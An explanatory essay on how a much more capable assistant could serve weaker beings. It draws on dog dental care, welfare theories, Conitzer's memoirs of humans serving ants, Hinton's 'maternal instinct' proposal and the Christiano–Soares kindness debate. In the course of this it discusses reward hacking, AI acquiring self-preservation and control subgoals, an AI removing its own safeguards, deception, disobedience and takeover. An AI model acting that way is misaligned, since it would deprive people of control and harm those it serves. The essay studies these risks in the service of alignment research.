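# How a highly capable system could serve the welfare of much less capable beings

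## What it is to act for a less capable being

Parents of infants and owners of animals act for beings that understand far less than they do. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, ask what would happen if people were the less capable ones. In all these cases, the more capable agent can be fully willing to help and still not know what would count as helping.

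When a dog cracks a tooth on a bone, bacteria can reach the pulp, the nerve and blood vessels inside. Veterinarians believe the infected tooth hurts for weeks or months until the nerve dies, stops hurting for months or years, and hurts again when signs of infection appear, according to the MSD Veterinary Manual's *Endodontic Disease in Small Animals*. The treatment is to pull the tooth or clean out and seal its root canals. Antibiotics alone can clear the swelling for a while, but Clinician's Brief's *Acute Facial Swelling Due to Periapical Abscess* warns that the signs return and that months of delay can rule out root canal treatment.

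The dog knows none of this, wants to stay away from the clinic, and may bite whoever treats it. Edwards, Hazel and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating risk factors that predict a dog's fear during veterinary consultations*, analysed owners' reports on 26,555 dogs. When a vet examined them, 41% showed mild to moderate fear and 14% showed severe or extreme fear. The exact share is uncertain, because earlier estimates run from 10% to 78.5%, depending on who judged the fear and where in the clinic. In a survey of veterinarians from Minnesota and Wisconsin, cited in *Effect of a Standardized Four-Week Desensitization and Counter-Conditioning Training Program*, 92.3% said that a dog had bitten them in the clinic at least once.

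The case raises four questions:

1. What does serving the dog mean? It wants to go home, and it would be better off with the tooth out.
2. How can the owner find out what the dog wants and what is good for it? Most dogs mask dental pain, as Reiter (2018), in *Dental Disorders of Dogs*, points out, and experts have long disputed how much oral decay hurts them, according to dvm360's *WVC 2018 global guidelines put dental health in the spotlight* (2018).
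3. How do the dog's wants apply to things it has no concept of? It wants the ache to stop. It has no view on root canals.
4. What should the owner do when the dog's wants would harm someone else? The vet is a *bystander*, meaning anyone affected by the help who is not the party being helped, and the dog wants to bite the vet.

In this report, the *assistant* is the more capable agent, whether a person or a machine, and the *weaker party* is the being it acts for. The *capability gap* is how far the assistant exceeds the weaker party in understanding, planning and power to act. This gap can be uneven. A dog's owner knows what bacteria do and can drive to the clinic, but only the dog can feel its infected tooth. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter by the computer scientist Conitzer built on a thought experiment about humans who serve ants, describes several uneven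 or modest gaps that might open between people and AI. An AI system might go only a little beyond what a talented person could reach after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute to its decisions with enough help. It might exceed people in speed, scale or engineering but understand the world less well than they do in some respects. Or it might be far ahead intellectually but have no idea what it is like to be human.

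### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

*Stated preferences* are what a being says it wants. The dog has none, though its whining might count. *Revealed preferences* are what its choices suggest it wants. When the dog refuses to move in the car park, it gives its owner plenty of evidence of these. *Informed preferences* are what it would want if it understood its situation.

Economists have long worked with revealed preferences, and machine learning took over the idea. The most common version in AI alignment, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is a model called Boltzmann rationality, which allows the chooser to make mistakes. The probability of a choice $c$ is

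$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the chooser expects from $c$, and $\beta$ is how reliably it picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random; as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best.

Suppose the dog pulls back from the clinic door nine times in ten. Then $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in expected utility between leaving and entering is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An observer can infer only this product, so a mild dislike that the dog acts on reliably gives the same figure as a strong dislike that it acts on erratically. A worse problem is that the dog's choice depends on what it expects. It expects a cold table and strange hands but not a year without toothache, because nothing in its experience connects the visit with the relief. Its choice shows how it ranks the outcomes it foresees,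 so its owner can't conclude that it would refuse dental treatment if it understood the benefit.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) adds reasons for caution that apply to people too. Revealed preferences cover only the choices a being actually faces, so they give little guidance in emergencies. People prefer things that harm them, and some want to harm others. They also come to want less in bad circumstances, so someone who has had little may ask for little. A dog that has learned to chew on the other side of its mouth may be in a similar position.

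Appealing to the dog's informed preferences solves only part of the problem. A dog that understood infection would presumably walk in by itself, but a creature that understood infection, anaesthesia and the coming year would not be much like this dog. Conitzer raises this doubt about ants: they would have to be different from what they are to comprehend the options, and it is unclear whether there is any answer to what they would then want. The tooth is a mild case, because the owner can start from the dog's existing wish not to hurt and add only better knowledge of the means. It is harder to say whether the dog would accept extra check-ups to keep the tooth, because its current wants don't determine how to weigh a frightening visit next spring against a better grip on a stick.

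### Three theories of welfare

*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a being's life goes for that being, which may differ from whether it gets what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three standard kinds of theory of welfare.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. A dog owner who follows Bentham would weigh an afternoon of fear and some soreness against months of toothache and book the operation, even when the pain has subsided, because it will probably come back. Hedonism does not always favour the cautious course, though. In *A Defense of Free-Roaming Cats from a Hedonist Account of Animal Well-Being*, Abbate (2019) argues on hedonist grounds that cat owners have a duty to let their cats outdoors, contrary to the common belief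 that cats should stay inside for their own safety and to protect wildlife. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experiences they liked, all of them illusory. Many people think that a life plugged into it would lack something. A comparable case for the dog would be a drug that permanently stopped the pain while the infection continued. A hedonist could find nothing wrong with this if the dog lost no pleasure as a result.

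Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the being gets what it wants. If only present desires count, then while the tooth throbs, the dog's wish for relief competes with its wish to leave the clinic. When the pain subsides, only the wish to leave remains, so the owner should take the dog home, which is hard to accept. Counting desires over the whole life favors the operation, since a dog without toothache will satisfy more of its wishes to eat and play. But even this is not enough for a being that cannot picture its alternatives. The usual example is a young man who has lived as a monk since early childhood. Offered the chance to leave and become a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of either life. Philosophers who suspect that he would have been better off outside appeal to informed desires, the ones he would have if he understood his options.

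The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attaches a condition to that move. On a desire theory, giving someone a thing they would want if informed, but do not actually want, does not benefit them. Anyone who thinks it does has adopted an objective list theory and is using hypothetical desires as evidence of what is on the list. The dog will never desire surgery, but it does desire relief, at least while the tooth hurts, so the operation can still serve a desire it has. An assistant could not use this defense for goods unconnected to anything the weaker party wants.

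Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge for people, are good for a being apart from its pleasure and desires. If health is on the dog's list, the infection is bad for it even when it feels nothing, and the owner should treat the tooth. Perfectionists, who think that things are good for a creature because they perfect its nature, would also ask what dogs do with their teeth. A root canal, unlike an extraction, keeps the tooth's form and function. The MSD Veterinary Manual says that vets recommend it more often for the canines and the large shearing teeth, although it costs more, can fail and needs more follow-up. Reiter, writing about extractions for gum disease, says that dogs do surprisingly well without the teeth. A hedonist might therefore choose the extraction where a perfectionist would pay for the root canal. Critics often call list theories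 elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them, and a dog, unlike a person, can't dispute what is on the list.

Philosophers also disagree about whether one theory of welfare fits every creature. The most common view is that one does, but some have proposed separate accounts for adults and children, or for humans and other animals. An assistant that is a different kind of being from the weaker party has to take a position on this, or it will judge that party's welfare by its own.

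### Two standards of success

If the owner does something about the tooth, whether it was a success depends on whose concepts we judge it by. Conitzer distinguishes doing what the weaker party would want, by its own concepts, from taking good care of it as the assistant understands good care. Conitzer writes that when people talk of aligning AI with humanity, they usually have the first in mind, because they expect to keep a significant degree of control over what happens.

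When a dog has an abscessed tooth, a good owner by the dog's concepts drives past the clinic, softens the food and hides antibiotics in cheese, while a good owner by the owner's concepts has the tooth removed. The owner's standard looks clearly better, partly because other people who know what an abscess is can look at the X-ray and check the decision. The dog cannot check it, and may struggle as hard against a needed extraction as against a pointless one, so the owner cannot judge from its struggling whether the decision was sound. If everyone able to check an assistant were less capable than it, they would have to take its standard on trust.

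Overriding the dog also has drawbacks that a confident owner may miss. According to *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats*, stress can distort an animal's physiological measurements and hamper the examination. Force can therefore spoil the information that was supposed to justify it. The review also cites a finding that 22% of dog owners would see the vet more often if the visit were less stressful for their pet.

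Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead judge an AI assistant by the norms that suit its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these norms. The proposal is attractive for people, who can take part in the negotiation while they still understand what is at issue. Veterinary practice already has similar norms, but dogs had no part in writing them.

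### How this differs from the principal-agent problem

Economists study a similar-sounding problem, in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* who may have other aims. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix 2022) gives the example of a car owner who wants only the necessary repairs from a mechanic who would profit from unnecessary ones. The car owner knows the goal but can't tell whether the mechanic is pursuing it. According to *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit 2022), economists working on this problem take the two parties' goals as given and different, and study which incentives will make the agent act for the principal.

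Korinek and Balwit divide AI alignment into three steps, any of which can fail: identifying the principal's goal, conveying it to the agent, and getting the agent to turn it into the right actions. With the dog, the trouble starts at the first step. An owner with no selfish interest in the matter, who would pay any bill, does not have the economists' problem, but still does not know whether the dog would be better served by a root canal or an extraction, or how much fear a healthy mouth is worth to it. *Assistance games*, formal models in which an assistant shares a person's goal but has to learn what it is, start from this position.

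The conveying step also fails. LaCroix argues that robust alignment between any two agents requires language, because simpler signals cannot carry enough information, and a dog has only simpler signals. In practice, someone else speaks for the dog. Hiestand (2022), in *The autonomy principle in companion veterinary medicine*, observes that the owner acts as an intermediary between vet and patient, and that veterinary ethics has shifted towards respect for autonomy. That autonomy is largely the owner's. The owner and vet therefore have an ordinary principal-agent problem of their own, and solving it would not solve the dog's.

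The contrast has limits, because people are often unsure of their own goals, as Korinek and Balwit stress. A car owner, for example, may not know whether an old car is worth repairing. A wide capability gap makes this uncertainty much worse, because the assistant has many options that the principal has never considered.

### Why the question matters for AI

People may end up in the dog's position. Gabriel expects that powerful AI systems will probably work too fast for anyone to direct them continuously, so they will have to make sound decisions by default, even in situations nobody foresaw. Conitzer goes further, suggesting that a system far more intelligent than people would probably have options that fit human concepts awkwardly at best. People have a large advantage over the dog because they have language, and with enough explanation they might be able to follow anything that mattered.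 Conitzer doubts this, noting that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. That is fairly weak evidence, since physicists use the theory with great success without such an understanding.

The gap in capability can be wider for some of the people a system serves than for others. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* imagines a household robot that works for two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The parents can correct the robot in words, but the toddler's ability to do so is much closer to the dog's.

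Animals are the other case. An AI system that advises owners on whether a limp or a swollen jaw needs a vet affects dogs as well as the owners who use it. Korinek and Balwit call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others, and *socially aligned* if it considers the welfare of everyone it affects, to the extent that society wants them included. A directly aligned adviser could help an owner who doesn't want to pay for a vet put off the visit. A socially aligned adviser would consider the dog's welfare only to the extent that society wants it included. Gabriel asks whether the interests of animals and other sentient life should count in alignment, and leaves the question open.

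### The evidence and its common limit

Some of the evidence on these questions comes from philosophers and computer scientists, who offer thought experiments, arguments, and formal models that assume a gap in capability. In experiments with animals the gap is real, but people are on the stronger side of it and, like the animals, have bodies that feel pain. Other experiments test machines that help weaker partners. Studies of *surrogates*, people who decide for someone unable to decide, compare their guesses with the person's actual wishes, and the law has rules for what surrogates may do. Surrogates and the people they decide for are both human, however, and have often known each other for years. Researchers can also observe what AI assistants already do for their users, who can still understand and reject much of the help.

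Nobody has yet observed an assistant as far beyond the people it served as people are beyond ants, so none of this comes from observing that case directly. As Conitzer points out, people also cannot give an example of an option that no person could have imagined.

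## A thought experiment: humans who serve ants

Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence across the board, sometimes compare people to ants. Conitzer takes the comparison literally in a chapter he posted online in August 2025. He imagines that ants have somehow arranged for humans, the more capable species, to serve them. The reader, who knows about fungi and planets, can see what the ants are missing. He writes seven short memoirs by imagined human servants, and most of them represent a way people might try to align a superintelligence.

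### The ground rules

Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible and asks only whether anyone should want it. He therefore sets aside whether a powerful AI would follow its instructions and whether it should serve anyone at all. He judges success by the ants' own concepts and leaves the ants roughly as they are. For people, he calls this the "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption. They can talk to the AI, and their knowledge and culture can grow, but nobody upgrades their brains. Without this rule, the humans could try to make the ants cleverer, which would shrink the capability gap without showing how to serve anyone across it.

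### Seven memoirs

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, caring more about the kill than about their own safety. They do these jobs far better than ants could, but they only do jobs that ants recognise. When ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans have no theory of infectious disease and don't feel they need one. They keep working, fairly contentedly, while the colonies collapse.

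One fix is to let the humans find their own ways to help and to reward them for success. In memoir 2 their reward is the satisfaction of killing an anteater, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They drop each animal beside a colony and spear it, sometimes after it has eaten many ants. AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a system collects its reward without doing what its designers meant to encourage. Their stock example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Conitzer points out that people can see that disaster coming, but the ants could not have foreseen the farms. Nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards either, though if the ants did understand, they would rather have had no humans at all.

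In Memoir 3, the humans must keep to their old tasks, which prevents the farms, but they can study in their spare time. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. As the colonies die, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time for research. An AI might end up like this if its developers trained it to copy demonstrations or barred it from acting on theories that people can't understand.

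In memoir 4, the humans may tell the ants what they have learned but may not intervene. They can tell the ants where food and predators are. Some ants still can't escape a predator they know about, and the humans, who would have speared it in memoir 1, have to let it eat them. The humans also can't explain infectious disease to the ants.

The real proposal behind this memoir is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component generates theories to account for the data, and another answers questions and estimates how likely each answer is to be true. Users could start from a summary and ask for the justification of each step. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's theories to be interpretable, as those of human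 science tend to be. If that is right, its users would be much better off than the ants.

Bengio and colleagues also plan a use that isn't in memoir 4. Their system could serve as a guardrail on other AI systems that take actions, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms and blocking it if the risk exceeded what people would accept. Ants with such a guardrail might get their antifungal from another agent. To specify the harm, they would need a concept of dead ants, which is much easier to form than a concept of fungicide.

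The humans in memoir 5 may act on their theories if the ants can recognise the action itself. They steer infected ants away from the colony and keep the others from following. They may not use an antifungal, and they eventually fail to contain the disease. Conitzer isn't sure that the restriction would prevent reward hacking. Humans who are free to redirect ants could send them towards anteaters, then rescue them at the last minute to collect the reward.

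Memoir 6 drops the limits on methods and protects particular things instead. The Ant Hill is a sacred concept, as are other parts of the ants' environment, so the humans may not move the ants into space or change the structure of their hills, but they may do anything else. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread across the galaxy to guard the ants against new diseases, meteorites, volcanic eruptions and eventually the ageing Sun, while the ants have no idea what a planet is. Conitzer doubts that anyone could neatly separate what is sacred from what is not, or that all the ants' concepts would correspond to something real. He also wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, which the rule forbids.

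Memoir 7 asks what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Alignment writers call the answers *extrapolated preferences*. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences interprets the little that ants can communicate, along with observations of what they do. After some controversy, it concludes that the ants would probably like a few of them to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for the travelers and they could watch other colonies develop. The humans build the spaceships, and the Council moves on to quantum mechanics.

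Conitzer links this memoir to the idea behind assistance games. But the doubt about informed preferences applies here too, and the Council's question may have no answer. The Council could give up on the question and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be applying its own theory of what is good for ants and no longer using the ants' concepts.

### Which gap researchers have in mind

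Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers, including some who worry about superhuman AI, are picturing a system with a smaller advantage over us than humans have over ants. He doesn't conclude that they are wasting their time. He considers five possibilities, including the modest and uneven gaps described in the previous section.

AI might not get much further than people do, either because human intelligence is already near a ceiling or because language and culture let people keep extending what they can understand. He finds the first reason implausible, given how recently humans appeared. He takes the second more seriously, but it would mean that people could eventually understand everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

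He finds it more realistic that AI will have special abilities. A system might suddenly release an organism that kills everyone, even if it could not devise a new scientific theory or keep itself going for more than a year. AI might also imitate people extremely well while understanding very little. Its speed and scale could still make it dangerous, or its presence could gradually break something society depends on.

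AI that is not superintelligent might also build AI that is. If developers only want to prevent this, they mainly have to make sure that nobody tricks the system into doing it and that the system doesn't do it by accident. If they want the system to help align its successor, Conitzer expects it to understand about as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence. Others put more weight on such help. Bengio and colleagues list building superintelligence more safely among the uses of their system. According to the forum essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, people would probably need one superintelligent AI to help align the next generation before they could safely move on to a stronger one. Each step in such a chain would cross a smaller gap in capability. But an early mistake could carry through to later systems, and people would still have to rely on the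 intermediate systems to report accurately.

The last possibility is a brilliant AI that doesn't know what it is like to be human. He compares it to the scientist in a well-known philosophical example who knows everything about colour but has never seen red, because she has spent her life in a black-and-white room. People could then teach the AI something it could not work out alone, if anyone found a way to convey it.

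This diagnosis is a guess about what other researchers are thinking, and he also offers a more mundane explanation, which is that they work where they can make progress. The guess has some support. The position paper *‘AI Alignment’ Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* identifies three concepts of alignment in the machine learning literature and argues that a measure that promotes one can set back another, partly because researchers have different threats in mind. Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which she edited with Nyholm and Zerilli and which also contains Conitzer's chapter. She distinguishes six goals called alignment and argues that different camps talk past each other because of hidden philosophical assumptions. Researchers evidently mean different things by the word, but it is harder to tell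 whether they differ over the size of the gap in particular.

### A "philosophy-complete" problem

Conitzer suggests that if the gap were as wide as the one between humans and ants, alignment might be a *philosophy-complete* problem. He adapts the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. If alignment is philosophy-complete, nobody could do it really well without resolving every problem in philosophy, or at least every sensible one.

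His main example is moral realism, the view that some things are right and others wrong as a matter of fact. If realism is true, a superintelligence is more likely than people are to discover those facts. It might be inclined to act on them even without alignment, or imperfect alignment might bring it close enough to work out the rest. People could then worry less about leaving decisions to it. If realism is false, the AI has no such facts to find, and errors in its instructions are harder to catch.

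Realism is less reassuring for the weaker party than this suggests. An ant that trusted humans to discover what is right would give up on having them do what ants want, which was the test. The right thing to do may also be bad for ants. Conitzer himself raises this possibility for humans in a footnote, where he supposes that it turns out to be right to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards.

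The claim of completeness is loose, and he says only that one may argue for it. In computer science, calling a problem complete requires showing that it covers the whole class. He names two philosophical questions that bear on alignment, moral realism and whether an outsider can know what another being's experience is like, and says that others are easy to add. An assistant can also act well without settling every question that bears on its choice. The dog's owner can have the infected tooth treated without knowing the correct theory of welfare, since most versions of the theories favour treatment and disagree only about whether to save the tooth or pull it. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that a more capable assistant, which has more options, will probably face more cases where the theories disagree, some of them more important than a tooth.

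People may still be able to make progress on a complete problem. When computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete, they usually stop looking for a fast method that always works and look for methods that do reasonably well in practice. Conitzer thinks people might do the same here, perhaps with help from AI that is advanced but not yet superhuman, or over a long period of reflection if they can avoid a race.

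### Whether people are like the ants

The chapter's series normally pairs opposing essays, but Nyholm and colleagues published this one without an opposing essay. The most relevant objections to it come from writers who were arguing about something else.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the argument that powerful AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. She thinks ants have plenty to offer, and estimates that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, which would more than cover its food. Humans don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the pay to them. AI can talk to people, so the comparison fails. She expects the objection that humans couldn't grasp most of an AI's concepts, and answers that a useful bargain needs very few of them. Humans and ants, for example, would both gain if humans could tell ants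 "go over there and we won't kill you".

Her point also applies to some of the memoirs. The ants in memoir 4 would be far safer if they could understand the message "keep away from that one", even without knowing what a fungus is. People follow medical advice in much the same way. But an ant that obeyed such messages could not tell whether it was going into quarantine or to an anteater, so being able to receive instructions does little to help it judge them.

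Instead of simply obeying an AI, people can ask it what will happen if they refuse, write down the answer and later check whether it was true. They can also put the same question to a second AI. These checks work even when nobody understands the method, as long as people can recognise the result when it comes. They are probably the best reason to think that people would fare better than the ants, but they fail when results take several lifetimes to appear or when people have no concept of them.

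People also differ from the ants in that they make the assistant. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers begin by training today's AI on a vast amount of human content. Such an AI starts with human concepts, whereas the humans in memoir 7 have to piece together the ants' concepts from outside. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, is less hopeful about more general AI agents. He expects them to perceive and act so differently from people that the two will typically share no framework for agreeing on values, any more than humans and other animals do. Both could be right about different stages, since a system that learned human concepts from text might later form others through its own experience. It could still use the human concepts when it talked to people, but some of its options might not fit those concepts.

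Other critics reject the premise that people will ever face such a gap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also argue that talk of "superintelligence" has muddled the discussion and that it helps to think about capability and power separately (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims about superintelligence and their view that control without alignment would be enough.

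That dispute is about whether the memoirs will ever apply. Conitzer assumes that superintelligence is worth thinking about, and argues that if people stood to AI as ants stand to humans, these ways of aligning it would fall short. Someone who thinks the gap will never open can still accept this conditional argument. A more serious difficulty is that he assumes more than a difference in ability. In every memoir from the second onwards, he specifies that the ants cannot understand something crucial, and most of the failures depend on this. A reader who expects that people could follow a good enough explanation will find nothing in the memoirs to change their mind.

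### Settling for less

Some readers will feel that the ants in one or two of the memoirs are doing fairly well. Conitzer allows for this, writing that perhaps people could settle for an AI that left many of the universe's opportunities unused, as long as they acknowledged the limitation.

Minai argues that people will have to settle for something of the kind. By analogy with bounded rationality, he defines *bounded alignment* as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible. He thinks people can expect no more because the traits that make an agent useful, such as autonomy, creativity and continuous learning, would also let it deceive and disobey. Even a robot waiter would need these traits. He concludes that people should ask of AI only what they ask of well-behaved humans and trained animals. But if an agent far more capable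 than everyone around it misbehaved even once in ten thousand times, that one lapse could do much more damage than a trained dog's.

Yampolskiy takes a stronger position in another chapter of the same volume. As Nyholm and colleagues summarise it, he argues that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence without sacrificing either safety or capability, so an AI that people could safely control would be no more capable than they are. The humans in memoirs 3, 4 and 5 likewise hold back much of their capability, with serious consequences. A collapsed colony is surely a bad result by the ants' own concepts. The ants in memoir 5 are probably still better off than they would be without humans, so whether the outcome is acceptable depends on what other outcomes were possible for them.

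The ants in memoir 6 are safe and undisturbed, but they miss out on life on other planets, which they have never conceived of. A desire theorist would say these ants have lost very little, while an objective list theorist might say they have lost a lot. The ground rules support the desire theorist's answer. If the ants' own concepts set the standard, it is odd to fault the humans for a loss that only a human would notice, so the case against memoir 6 is weaker than the case against the first five.

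This should not give people too much comfort, because they already know about other planets and some want to go there. They also want to find things out for themselves. An AI that kept human life in its present form would frustrate these wants.

### What the memoirs can establish

The thought experiment in Memoir 5 shows that humans could lose the colony even if they kept perfectly to the rule that the assistant may take only actions the weaker party recognises. It doesn't show how often such outcomes would occur, and it can't show that every other rule has a similar flaw. Conitzer says he may have missed something important and would be very interested in a design that avoids all the problems he describes.

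One option is to let the ants judge the results and let the humans choose the methods. The ants would approve of live ants and full food stores, and the humans could use any method that produced them. This would permit the antifungal and forbid the anteater farms, because the ants would notice the anteaters eating them. This approach resembles the guardrail Bengio and colleagues propose. However, the humans might still learn to produce colonies that only looked healthy, and the ants would miss any harm too slow for them to connect with its cause. The ants also couldn't judge the spaceships, so the humans would need another way to decide whether to build them.

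## Would caring about weaker beings give them what they want?

Conitzer imagines humans serving ants under various rules, and in most of the memoirs the rules fail the ants. One might instead build an assistant that cares about the weaker party, in the hope that it would need fewer rules. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on neural networks, has recommended something like this since August 2025.

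### An AI mother

Hinton expects any smart AI agent to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He told a conference in Las Vegas that people should therefore give such systems "maternal instincts" rather than try to dominate them (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). His reason was that a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He repeated the proposal in Toronto in 2026, urging tech leaders to stop picturing superintelligence as an executive assistant and to make it care more about people than about itself (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

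A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't choose where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. A loving mother does what she thinks is good for her baby, which is only sometimes what the baby wants. Hinton seems to expect the same of AI. He said in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but would often take control from them because "that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The example of the baby therefore gives some support to the hope that a stronger being can be devoted to a weaker one, but much less to the idea that the weaker one stays in charge.

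Parents also raise children to need them less, handing over decisions as the child learns to make them. Most would think they had failed if the child still needed them to choose its meals at thirty. Hinton partly addressed this in Toronto, where one of his slides said that an AI with a maternal instinct would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". Such a mother would encourage people to develop, but they would never catch up with her, so her care would have no natural end. Human mothers also learn from having been babies themselves and from their children, who eventually grow up and tell them what they got wrong. An AI mother would lack both sources of knowledge.

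The most common complaint is that Hinton offers no method for giving AI maternal instincts. According to Entrepreneur, he said he didn't know how to do it technically and urged researchers to work on it. In Toronto, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". TechCentral.ie argues that people reach for the metaphor of a mother because they lack an engineering answer, and cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. This is a good reason to think nobody can copy the human instinct directly into a machine, but it doesn't rule out producing a similar concern in another way.

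Even if developers gave a system a maternal instinct, a system that can rewrite its own code might remove it. Hinton answered in 2025 that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want people to die. An agent that cares about someone does have a reason to avoid becoming one that doesn't, but this answer assumes that the system foresees what its changes will do. By October 2026, at a science festival in Tenerife, he was treating it as an open question whether developers could make the instinct last, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

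*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) is an early attempt at a method. It starts by reversing the roles, so the network is first a child that learns to care from a mother network and then has to manage without it. In the network's toy world, a few people get thirsty and ask for water, which it must bring within two steps. It can instead ignore them and earn a reward from its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned.

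Balogh gives the network a fixed scale on which 1 means no harm, 0.2 a missed request and 0 a poisoning. The network learns to score each action by the worst harm it might have to accept if it took that action and then did its best. If any action scores at least one half, it may choose only among those that do, however large the reward for its own task. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Doing its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to fetch clean water, so that option scores 0.2 and the network has to swap the water at once. Balogh proves that a softer rule, which multiplies the network's reward by a care score, fails once the task reward is large enough. In the trials, networks with the threshold rule caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

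This partly meets Hinton's demand that AI should care about people more than about itself. But Balogh has no general result on whether a network that could remove the rule would keep it. The network also never has to work out what is good for anyone, because Balogh has already specified that thirsty people need clean water. An AI mother would have to deal with people whose good is much harder to specify.

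### Christiano and Soares on kindness

In 2023, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued online about how much an AI might care for weaker beings and whether its care would do them any good. Christiano disputed the prediction that an AI which had taken power would care so little about people that it would kill them and use their atoms. He still thought a takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people.

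Christiano used "kindness" narrowly to mean how much of its resources an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. People have some kindness in this sense. They like having cows around, but they also care a little about whether the actual cows get what the cows want, and about not doing things to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood. Christiano thought it safe to say that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources (a millionth of an $80,000 household income is eight cents) to whatever weak agents happened to exist.

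Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has been able to observe, and they have this much kindness. Christiano therefore found it odd to be confident that an AI would have a million times less. He considered the objection that any species might assume its own quirks are widespread, and that humans ask about kindness only because they happen to be kind. This objection would be fair against someone who expected AI to like art because humans do. But every species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it, whether or not the species is kind itself. He also saw almost no selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness, because they take so few resources.

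One counterargument impressed Christiano. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, and they might have lost their kindness if it had kept shaping them as they became clever. Developers do keep training AI as it becomes more capable, but he thought this would matter only if they trained it for a long time on tasks where kindness was a real disadvantage.

Christiano gave no data to support the figure of a millionth, though it is low enough to be easy to believe. Other participants objected that people spend far more on eating animals than on helping them. Christiano had allowed for this, saying that people kill cows when it serves some other goal but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. His argument is about whether an AI would spare people when sparing them takes almost no resources. It doesn't show that the AI would treat people well when it could gain by treating them badly.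 Cows, for example, fare rather badly because humans care about them only slightly and also want beef.

Soares conceded that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. But he objected that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weak agent, and few of them are good for it. An AI might grant people's wishes, leaving only the most careful and conscientious alive and well. It might act on their stated preferences, their revealed ones, or the half-formed ones of people who had never thought much about what they wanted. An AI trying to satisfy a baby would have to decide whether to let it grow older, though the baby has no preference either way.

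He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually raised the fish to a higher state and taught them the meaning of friendship. He expected people who met a young alien civilisation to teach the aliens about friendship too, instead of just giving them what they wanted. If he is right, people who help weaker beings also want to improve them, and an AI might want to improve people according to its own, different ideas of improvement.

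Christiano thought that ordinary people avoid this mistake without much trouble. If they are trying to help some creatures and the creatures really dislike the help, they try something else. He accepted that some utilitarians might continue anyway, but expected most people to ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to be killed, and not kill them. People also respect one another's autonomy without first working out what everybody would want after perfect reflection. The weaker species in his example could communicate clearly and had preferences about as coherent as human ones. That describes people facing an AI fairly well, but not fish, which can't tell us when they object to our help.

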